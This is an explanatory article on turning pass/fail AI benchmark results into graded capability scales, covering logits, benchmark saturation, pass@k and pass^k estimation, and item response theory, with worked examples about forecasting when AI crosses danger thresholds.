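# Turning pass/fail AI task results into continuous capability scales

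## What pass/fail results leave out and what a scale must supply

Companies, governments and independent researchers test AI systems mostly by setting them tasks, such as answering an exam question, repairing a program or breaking into a practice computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. On most benchmarks, each run is marked pass or fail, and the headline score is the percentage of passes. These scores help developers decide what to release and help officials write rules. They also serve as evidence about how soon AI systems will be able to do serious harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon.

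A percentage of passes is poor evidence on that point, so researchers have borrowed or invented several ways to turn pass/fail records into graded scales. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, publishes a chart that places each AI model by the length of the software tasks it can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls it the most famous chart in AI. Other groups merge dozens of benchmarks into a single index. Every such method adds assumptions that the pass/fail results do not contain, and any forecast depends heavily on those assumptions.

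### From attempt to verdict

A task has a defined input and a criterion for success. The AI model attempts it, often over many steps in which it runs commands and edits files. A scorer, usually a program, then checks the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, describes tests in these terms, and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has the same parts. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, the scorer runs the project's own test suite. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

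An attempt that fixes nine failing tests out of ten therefore gets the same score as an attempt that does nothing. METR tried giving partial credit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that with continuous scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged half marks on tasks that take people nearly two hours. METR's researchers thought this method got more information from the longest tasks but overestimated recent AI models, because averaging half marks is easier than achieving a full human-level result half the time.

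A pass/fail result can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Other tasks omit a detail that the scorer requires, such as where to save a file. With the newest AI models, a score of 0% over many attempts is more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable model. This matters a good deal when the task tests for a dangerous capability, because people may wrongly take the zero as reassurance.

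Even with a sound task, one attempt is weak evidence of what an AI model can do, because its output varies from run to run and it may pass today and fail tomorrow. Each result depends on a success probability, the chance that a given AI model passes a given task on one attempt. Testers estimate this probability by repeating the attempt and counting the passes. The estimate is crude when the probability is near zero. For example, an AI model with a success probability of 1.2% has a nearly 90% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

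### Four tasks and two AI models

In an invented example, four tasks take skilled people 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. AI model B comes out eight months after AI model A, and both have attempted the tasks enough times for their success probabilities to be known.

| Human time | AI model A | AI model B | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 98.8% | 8.8 |
| 16 minutes | 50% | 90% | 40 |
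| 64 minutes | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 256 minutes | 1.2% | 10% | 8.8 |
| Average | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.4 |

Suppose the danger threshold, the capability level judged in advance to make serious harm feasible, is 50% success on the 256-minute task. A yes/no test returns "not reached" for both A and B, although B is about eight times as likely to pass that task.

The average pass rate does rise, but the size of the gain depends on which tasks the test contains. The gain from A to B would be 8.8 points on a test with only the 4-minute and 256-minute tasks, but 40 points on a test with only the 16-minute and 64-minute tasks, for the same AI models over the same eight months. Real benchmarks differ at least this much. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set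 of competition problems. GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

A percentage also cannot rise above 100. Anthropic reports that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified went from 40% to over 80% in a year, and no AI model can add another 40 points. Suppose that in the invented example AI models C, D and E follow at eight-month intervals, and each has the same success rate on every task as its predecessor had on a task one quarter as long. The averages from A to E are then 37.8%, 62.2%, 84.7%, 97.2% and 99.7%. The averages almost stop rising, even though each new model can still handle tasks four times as long as its predecessor could.

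Something similar happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Guessing earns 25%, and errors in about 6.5% of the questions limit legitimate scores to roughly 93%, so the usable range was always narrower than 0 to 100%.

This end state is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best AI models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top scores bunch together well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of AI model may spread them out again. The paper's saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²),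 which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, the standard error is calculated as if a test of n questions had only √n. On a 400-question test with a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 88%, the standard error is 9.5 points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which the paper classes as high. It found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks, more often in older ones.

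Testers respond by moving to harder benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls the result a moving battery, in which the set of informative tests keeps changing and comparisons over long periods become less reliable. A score of 45% on a new test can't be compared directly with 90% on an old one because the two scores have no common unit.

### What kind of number a pass rate is

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how much one can alter the numbers without making them less useful. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, gives only order, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts. One can multiply the numbers by a constant and add another, as in converting Celsius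 to Fahrenheit, but if one squared them, equal differences would no longer mean equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, point out that percentages fit awkwardly into Stevens's scale types, because a fraction with limits at both ends does not allow even the addition of a constant. They also object, fairly, to using those types as a rulebook, since the right treatment of a number depends on the question. If the question is what share of these particular tasks an AI model passes, a pass rate is a good measure, and 20% is twice 10%. But when the pass rate is used as a measure of capability, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, it gives little more than an order: a higher score suggests a better AI model, but a small difference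 in score might correspond to a large one in capability, or the reverse.

The saturation index can keep benchmarks in nearly the same order even when its values change greatly. Counting all 400 questions in the test above lowers the index from 0.84 to 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their 60 benchmarks, the ranking barely moved (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category.

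Lewis notes that if every AI model either always passed or always failed each task, the results would rank tasks and AI models without showing how far apart they were. A statistical model can estimate those distances only if AI models pass some tasks some of the time, and only if that variation reflects ability and not noise in the test.

The usual way to use it is to convert probabilities to odds. The odds of success are the success probability p divided by the probability of failure, p/(1−p), so they are 1 to 1 at 50%, 9 to 1 at 90% and 1 to 9 at 10%. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%, and it has no upper or lower limit. On the four tasks A's logits are 2.2, 0, −2.2 and −4.4, and B's are 4.4, 2.2, 0 and −2.2. B leads by 2.2 on every task, meaning its odds are nine times A's, so the gain no longer depends on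 the mix of tasks. The numbers in this example were chosen to make the gain constant, and real records are never so neat. An AI model that has failed every attempt also has no finite logit, because the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity.

### Two forecasts from the same results

Suppose an official asks when AI will cross the danger threshold, set at a 50% pass rate on the 256-minute task. The pass rate rose from 1.2% to 10% in 8 months, or 1.1 points a month, so the remaining 40 points would take about 36 months. On the logit scale, where 50% is 0, the same results rose from −4.4 to −2.2, so the remaining 2.2 would take another 8 months. Both calculations extend a straight line through the same two results. Choosing a scale therefore means assuming how progress will continue, and here that choice changes the forecast by 28 months.

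Extended backward, the straight line in pass rate reaches zero about a month before A's release and is negative before that. A straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages, and that curve always stays between 0 and 100%. This is one reason forecasters have used such curves. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) includes a method that fits one directly to benchmark scores by release date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which builds a composite index, assumes an S-shaped link between capability and score on each benchmark.

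But other scales besides the logit also keep success rates between 0% and 100%. Replacing the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, an equally conventional S-shaped curve, moves the crossing from 8 months to about 11. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle of the range but differ at the extremes, where early results on dangerous tasks usually fall.

Past data give limited help in choosing a curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted several curves to the record scores on each benchmark and compared them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). On MMLU, the logistic curve narrowly beat a straight line, 25.9 to 27.0. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the straight line won clearly, 36.0 to 43.5. A curve that will flatten later can also look just like one that will not. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reported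 that, within its own statistical model, an S-shaped curve matched METR's data better than the exponential growth METR had fitted. The next AI model released did not show the predicted leveling-off, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts. Because METR's measure has no ceiling at 100%, that leveling-off was a claim about AI progress, not a consequence of the units.

The choice of scale can change which of two fields appears to have improved faster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the start and end of a year-long forecasting survey. They rose from 35% to 82% on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and from 2% to 40.7% on FrontierMath. Hacking gained more in percentage points (47 against 38.7), but mathematics gained more in logits (3.5 against 2.1). Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend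 on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it tried.

### The rate of approach

What the official wants is the rate of approach, meaning the distance left to the danger threshold divided by the speed of progress. It comes out as a length of time, so a smaller figure means a faster approach. If x stands for position on some scale, and A and B are eight months apart, then

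months to threshold = 8 × (x at threshold − x of B) / (x of B − x of A).

Multiplying every x by a constant, or adding a constant to every x, does not change the forecast, but a nonlinear transformation, such as converting percentages to logits, does. A forecast of this kind therefore needs an interval scale but not a true zero. It also needs x to change at a constant rate over calendar time, which cannot be checked with only two AI models.

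For any method that turns passes and fails into a scale, readers need to know what it assumes, what one unit means, and whether equal steps mean equal progress toward harm. One unit of the pass rate is one more success per hundred attempts, and the method assumes little until someone extrapolates the trend. One unit on the logit scale multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, and a forecast assumes that the odds keep multiplying at a constant rate.

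The question about harm is harder to answer because it depends on the use. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where only the last fraction of a percent of reliability counts, with scientific discovery, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry without penalty, while an attacker with only one chance needs reliability closer to an autopilot's.

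Real danger thresholds are seldom as precise as 50% on one task. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in 2023, an AI model could reach "high" biological and chemical risk by giving people with basic training enough help to create a threat. The 421 forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI analyzed came close on several benchmarks. For example, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. But they gave a median chance of only 30% that OpenAI's biological and chemical risk rating would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. One such event is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but many of the forecasters had explained that they didn't expect AI models to give non-experts meaningful help.

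## The chance of success within k attempts (pass@k)

A pass/fail task yields a graded measure as soon as a tester allows more than one attempt at it. Suppose an AI model has success probability p on a task, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. All of k attempts then fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which researchers write as pass@k, is therefore

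pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the invented example, AI model B passes the 256-minute task 10% of the time, and AI model A passes it 1 time in 82 (about 1.2%). B needs 7 attempts to have a more than 50% chance of at least one success, and A needs 57. The number of attempts needed separates two AI models that got the same result on the yes/no test.

The number of attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success is ln 2 / −ln(1−p), rounded up, or roughly 0.69/p when p is small. Its logarithm makes a usable scale. Without the rounding, the logarithm fell from 4.0 for A to 1.9 for B in eight months. At that pace it would reach 0, where a single attempt gives an even chance, in another 7 months. The logit forecast was similar, at 8 months, because odds and probability are nearly equal when successes are rare. The count can't distinguish among tasks with a success probability of 50% or more,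 since they all need just one attempt.

The date at which AI crosses a danger threshold also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, so a threshold has a single crossing date only if it specifies that number. In the example, B has crossed the threshold for an attacker who gets seven attempts, but A had already crossed it eight months earlier for an attacker who gets 57.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

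The measure became standard with Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write computer programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. Earlier researchers had made k attempts per problem and recorded whether any passed, which gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues made n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the successes c, and for every k up to 100 computed

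estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

The formula treats any k of the n recorded attempts as a fair sample. Of the C(n, k) possible selections, C(n−c, k) contain only failures. The estimate is the probability that a randomly chosen set of k recorded attempts includes a success, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also describes it. With two successes in ten attempts and k = 5, 56 of the 252 selections miss both successes, so the estimate is 77.8%. Each selection has probability (1−p)^k of containing only failures, so the expected fraction of all-failure selections is also (1−p)^k. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but it can be computed only for k up to n.

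Substituting the observed pass rate c/n for p in the original formula underestimates pass@k on average. Because (1−p)^k is convex, underestimating p raises the predicted failure rate more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. For example, if p is 10% and k is 5, the true pass@k is 41.0%, but the estimate from ten attempts averages 34.9%.

Codex passed 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on one attempt and 70.2% within 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. It would need 1, 4 and 139 attempts to have at least an even chance of solving them. Codex would usually fail both of the last two problems on a single attempt, so one attempt each would rarely distinguish them.

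The success probability also depends on the AI model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much its output varies. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because varied attempts are less likely to repeat the same mistake. A test run at the best temperature for a single attempt therefore understates the chance of success within many attempts.

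### What a run of failures rules out

If every attempt fails, the estimate is zero for every k, but the failures still limit how large p can be. After n failures and no successes, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. This limit comes from setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1−p)^n, to 5% and solving for p, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%. A tester needs 245 failures in a row to rule out a success probability as high as A's on the 256-minute task.

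The same evidence is much less reassuring for pass@k. After n straight failures, the tester still cannot exclude a 95% chance of at least one success in another n attempts. To show that the chance of a success in 100 attempts is at most 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 straight failures. Few testers of dangerous capabilities can run that many attempts, so researchers have tried to predict the results of many attempts from a few.

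### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The evidence for such predictions comes largely from the experiments in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets: two of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and MATH), one of theorems to prove in the computer-checked language Lean, and one of competition programming (CodeContests). On a fifth set, the real programming problems of SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made only 250 attempts per problem, to limit costs. Its pass rate rose from 15.9% on one attempt to 56% within 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% on a single attempt.

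Some of the steepest gains came from weak AI models. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. But all eight models in the Pythia research family failed every CodeContests problem in all 10,000 attempts.

Retries can therefore substitute for a better AI model, sometimes at a lower price. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. In the invented example, A averages 69% across the four tasks with ten attempts per task, while B, released eight months later, averages 62% with one.

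Brown and colleagues call the share of problems solved within k attempts "coverage", and found that it often followed the curve

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b),

with a and b fitted to each AI model and set of problems. Both are negative, so coverage climbs toward 100% as k grows. The fit was visibly poor in places, most of all for the smaller Llama on the Lean theorems.

Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the logarithm of k. Models from the same family gave similar S-shaped curves, shifted sideways. Within a family, then, raising coverage from one given level to another takes roughly the same multiple of attempts for every model. If that held generally, the gap between two AI models could be stated as a factor, such as one needing 30 times as many attempts as the other to reach the same coverage. But the evidence comes only from comparisons within families on two sets of problems,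 MATH and CodeContests, which is too little to support comparisons across developers and years.

### Why a benchmark's failures fall slowly

Brown and colleagues' fitted curve implies that, once coverage is high, the average chance that all k attempts fail shrinks only as a power law, k^b, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. This is puzzling because on a single task that chance is (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. With p at 10%, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred.

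Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that both patterns hold in the same data. They used the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and records of jailbreaking (getting an AI model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse) for 159 requests. Failure fell exponentially on each individual problem or request, and the power law appeared only in the average.

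The average failure rate after k attempts depends on how many tasks have a success probability p close to zero. Tasks with p well above 1/k have almost certainly been solved by then, and tasks with p well below 1/k almost certainly have not, so the average is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact average is 1/(k+1), or 9.1% after ten attempts and 1.0% after a hundred. Each task's failure rate still falls exponentially in this case, but the average falls more slowly because harder tasks always remain.

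Schaeffer and colleagues proved in general that if the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), for positive constants C and b, then the average failure rate approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b) for large k. Here Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is a constant for a given b. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate also implies such a density near zero. A smaller b means a larger share of very hard tasks and slower progress. At b = 1/2, cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

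One AI model in the jailbreaking data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the pattern. The average failure rate of attacks on it fell faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

Slow improvement in a benchmark's success rate with more attempts therefore reflects its mix of tasks, and is poor evidence that a model will keep failing any particular dangerous task when it can retry.

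### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

The simplest way to forecast success within many attempts is to fit a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several problems with this method. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. Any power law may appear only at values of k larger than the tester has tried. In their tests, the line often predicted pass rates above 100%.

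Their alternative assumes that each task's success probability p is drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The tester chooses the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely, then averages 1−(1−p)^k over the fitted curve. Near zero, the beta density behaves like p^(α−1), so α plays the same role as b in the power law. Because hard tasks determine pass@k when k is large, the method also gives each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far.

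Kazdan and colleagues checked the forecasts against existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking. Using roughly 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted the chance of success within 10 to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were more accurate than those from the straight line or from Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier way of fitting a distribution. The records had too few attempts to measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000. Companies with hundreds of millions of users need forecasts for far more attempts than these tests covered.

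In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (September 2026) proved a limit on what any such method can learn from success counts alone. If a tester makes n attempts at each of many tasks, the counts determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success probabilities p, which are the averages across tasks of p, p², and so on up to p^n. The average chance of failing all k attempts is the average of (1−p)^k, which expands into powers of p up to p^k. The counts therefore determine pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, they generally leave a range of possible values, even with unlimited tasks, because more tasks make the estimates of those n moments more precise but don't add another moment.

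A small example shows how wide the range can be. In one benchmark, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In another, half the tasks have a success probability of 21.1% and half have 78.9%. With three attempts per task, both benchmarks give the same results, with equal shares of tasks showing zero, one, two and three successes, so testing more tasks this way would not distinguish them. Yet the chance that all of 100 attempts at a task fail, averaged over tasks, is 1% on the first benchmark and about one in 40 billion on the second.

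Singh and Singh calculated the ranges for real data, treating Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts per problem as the truth. They then worked out what a tester with 16 or 64 attempts per problem, and otherwise perfect data, could have concluded about failure after 1,000 attempts.

| Problems and AI model | Average chance of failing 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts per problem | Range from 64 attempts per problem |
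|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

Estimates from 64 attempts per problem look precise here because the calculation assumes that the tester knows the distribution of counts exactly. With 100 to 150 real tasks, the uncertainty is much greater. Singh and Singh give a cruder bound that allows for this uncertainty and uses only the number of tasks with no success. For the smaller Llama on MATH, 16 attempts per problem would typically place the average chance of failing all 1,000 attempts between practically zero and 42%.

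Fitting a beta distribution avoids the wide ranges by assuming values for the missing moments, and those values can be wrong. On GSM8K, a fit to 64 attempts per problem put the average chance of failing all 1,000 attempts at 0.001%, about 200 times too low. Nearly all of the true figure came from one hard problem, which the larger Llama solved 13 times in 10,000, and the fitted curve missed it. On the other three sets, the fit erred the other way, by 6 to 43%, and made eventual success look less likely than it was. That error is more worrying when the task is dangerous. Singh and Singh ask testers to publish such forecasts separately from direct estimates, together with the range of values consistent with the data.

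All these methods predict how the same AI model will do with more attempts. A forecast of when AI will reach a danger threshold has to predict how a better model will do, and retries can help with that indirectly. Small models often score near zero on a single attempt at a hard benchmark, which leaves no trend to extend. Their scores within k attempts are higher and may show a trend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested this by fitting one S-shaped surface to accuracy as a function of model size and the logarithm of k, then using it to predict how larger models would do on a single attempt.

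The pass@k forecasts were generally better than those from single-attempt scores alone, but worse than those from tests in which the small models saw part of a worked solution. Retries can add information because a benchmark's pass@k depends on how success probabilities are spread across tasks, which the single-attempt average doesn't show. Partial solutions can also give an AI model a score above zero on problems it would otherwise need thousands of attempts to solve. The experiments covered mathematics and exam questions and extrapolated over model size, so they are only indirect evidence of how models will perform on dangerous tasks or when they will reach a given capability.

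The choice of k can also change which AI model has the higher average score across tasks, although on any single task a higher p gives a higher pass@k for every k. Suppose one AI model always passes 30% of tasks and never passes the rest, while another has a 10% chance on every task. The first leads 30% to 10% with one attempt per task but trails 30% to 65% with ten. Van Adrichem and colleagues found such ranking changes among seven weak AI models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agreement between the pass@k ranking and the ranking by average accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.62 at k = 5 to 0.05 at k = 50. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) similarly found that some training methods brought fast early gains on single attempts, but success within 100 attempts later dropped. Trends in pass@100 and single-attempt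 scores may therefore show different speeds of progress for the same series of AI models.

### When an attacker can use retries

The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts are independent and that the success probability p stays the same. Testers can arrange this. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) restored the databases to their starting state before every attempt at 507 simulated business tasks, so that earlier attempts couldn't affect later ones. An attacker has less control over these conditions. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on half of all computers and never on the other half. The average success probability is 10%, so the formula gives a 52% chance of success within seven attempts. But seven attempts at one computer succeed only 40% of the time on average, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. Whether the formula's assumptions hold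 is also a question for METR's data, which contain repeated attempts at each task.

Retries can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because a person or AI model that studies why an attempt failed may raise p on the next one. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods, including program repair guided by error messages and jailbreaks that adapt to earlier refusals. Brown and colleagues also kept attempts separate, so their curves may understate what an attacker who learns from failed attempts could achieve.

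To use a success among k attempts, someone also has to recognise it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a version of Codex with extra training passed 77.5% of problems within 100 attempts when the tests were used to pick out a working program. When the researchers had to submit one program without running the tests, the best selection rule they report passed 44.5%. Brown and colleagues found a wider gap on MATH. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the smaller Llama's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But a majority vote can't find a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts, and the best of three common selection methods, including majority vote, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

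Faulty checkers distort the score. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected some correct solutions. Wrongly accepted answers do more harm as k grows, because one is enough to count a problem as solved. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 partly because a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to produce a correct answer. This problem is not always serious. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama's correct GSM8K answers and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them.

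Finally, retries must be cheap. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading AI model, so the 57 attempts that A needs would cost $171,000 to $285,000.

Some attackers risk alerting the victim each time they fail. Suppose each failure leads with probability d to detection, which ends the attack. The odds of succeeding before detection are then p/(1−p) divided by d. If d is 10%, B's chance on the longest task is 53% even with unlimited retries, and A's is 11%. Dividing the odds by a constant shifts every logit by the same amount, so A and B remain 2.2 logits apart. The logit scale therefore describes progress well in this case, unlike pass@k with unlimited attempts, which approaches 100% for both.

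These conditions vary with the kind of harm. A person attacking a private copy of a program can reset it, see at once whether the attack worked, and try again unobserved, so pass@k for a large k is a fair guide. Single-attempt success is a better guide for a novice following an AI model's instructions for growing a pathogen, because each trial takes materials and weeks of laboratory work, and the novice may be unable to tell which of a hundred sets of instructions is right. Kazdan and colleagues mention services with billions of interactions a day. If safeguards fail once in a million requests, they would fail about 1,000 times in a billion requests, even if no user ever tried twice.

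### Success on every attempt

When failure has serious consequences, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is more useful than pass@k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), real runs often deviate from this because they influence one another. Given c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only successes.

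This estimate is very noisy when k is close to n. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), eight of ten attempts succeed. For k = 8, the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row are well served. But if p is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. The formula is right on average only because it would have given 20% for nine successes and 100% for ten.

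Large tests with many repetitions are more informative. Li and colleagues ran 18 AI models 20 times on each of their business tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed only 0.03% of them every time. So it handled nearly half the tasks almost without fail, and most of its failures were on the rest. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B was much less consistent. It succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts, solving 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.9% every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that programming agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to pass all three attempts at a task instead of at least one.

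*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass^k as a pessimistic bound on an AI model's capability, and notes that many papers report only single-attempt success, often from one run. Pass^k is the relevant figure for most users, and it can be for an attacker too. Suppose an operation has 20 steps, none of which the attacker can repeat without raising an alarm. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole operation succeeds 12% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 99% raises the operation's to 82%. The chance of passing any given step at least once in 20 attempts was already practically 100% before this improvement.

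## Item response theory applied to a security benchmark

A test of 11 AI models on 250 tasks involves 2,750 success probabilities, often with only a few attempts behind each. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models first used for school tests, replaces them with far fewer numbers. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, 261 numbers in all, and assumes that

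logit of success = θ − b.

An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time.

The invented four-task example fits this model exactly. If AI model A's ability is set to 0, the 16-minute task's difficulty is also 0, because A passes it half the time. A's logits on the other tasks (2.2, −2.2 and −4.4) give difficulties of −2.2, 2.2 and 4.4. AI model B passes the 64-minute task half the time, so its ability equals that task's difficulty, 2.2. These two abilities and four difficulties reproduce all eight success probabilities. For example, B's logit on the 256-minute task is 2.2 − 4.4 = −2.2, a 10% chance of success.

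### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Testers start from a table of passes and fails, with a row for each AI model and a column for each task. Stanford AIMS Lab, a group that studies AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix. Estimating ability and difficulty from it looks circular, because a pass counts for more on a hard task, but a task is hard only if able AI models fail it. Maximum likelihood estimates both at once by choosing the values that make the observed table most probable. In the Rasch model, these values make the predicted number of passes equal the actual number for every AI model and every task.

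A computer finds these values by repeated correction. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0, so it predicts a 50% chance of passing each task and an average of 2 passes per round of four tasks for both A and B. A actually averages 1.51 and B 2.49. The usual correction divides the gap between actual and predicted passes by the sum of p(1−p) over the tasks, which is 1 here, so A moves to −0.49 and B to 0.49. The same calculation for the tasks, with the sign reversed, gives difficulties of −1.78, −0.80, 0.80 and 1.78. The computer then repeats the process with new predictions. B's lead over A is 0.98 after one correction and 1.45 after two, and it settles at 2.2.

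*Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching module, explains that this method's task estimates stay biased however many people take the test, because every new test-taker adds another ability to estimate. The remedy is to average over a plausible range of abilities instead of estimating each one. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) describes a second weakness. The results depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so an error in one AI model's estimated ability can spread to the difficulty estimates for the tasks it attempted, especially when attempts are few.

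### Tasks that separate AI models more sharply than others

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each task:

logit of success = a(θ − b).

Suppose one AI model's ability is one unit below a task's difficulty and another's is one unit above. If *a* is 0.5, they pass 38% and 62% of the time. If *a* is 2, they pass 12% and 88% of the time.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether real tasks differ in this way, using 192 AI models and eight benchmarks of safe behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. But the estimates depended heavily on which AI models were included. When the researchers estimated discrimination separately on two random halves of the AI models, the 25 items of one benchmark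 that discriminated most in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding a prior, which pulls extreme estimates toward typical values, raised this to 68%.

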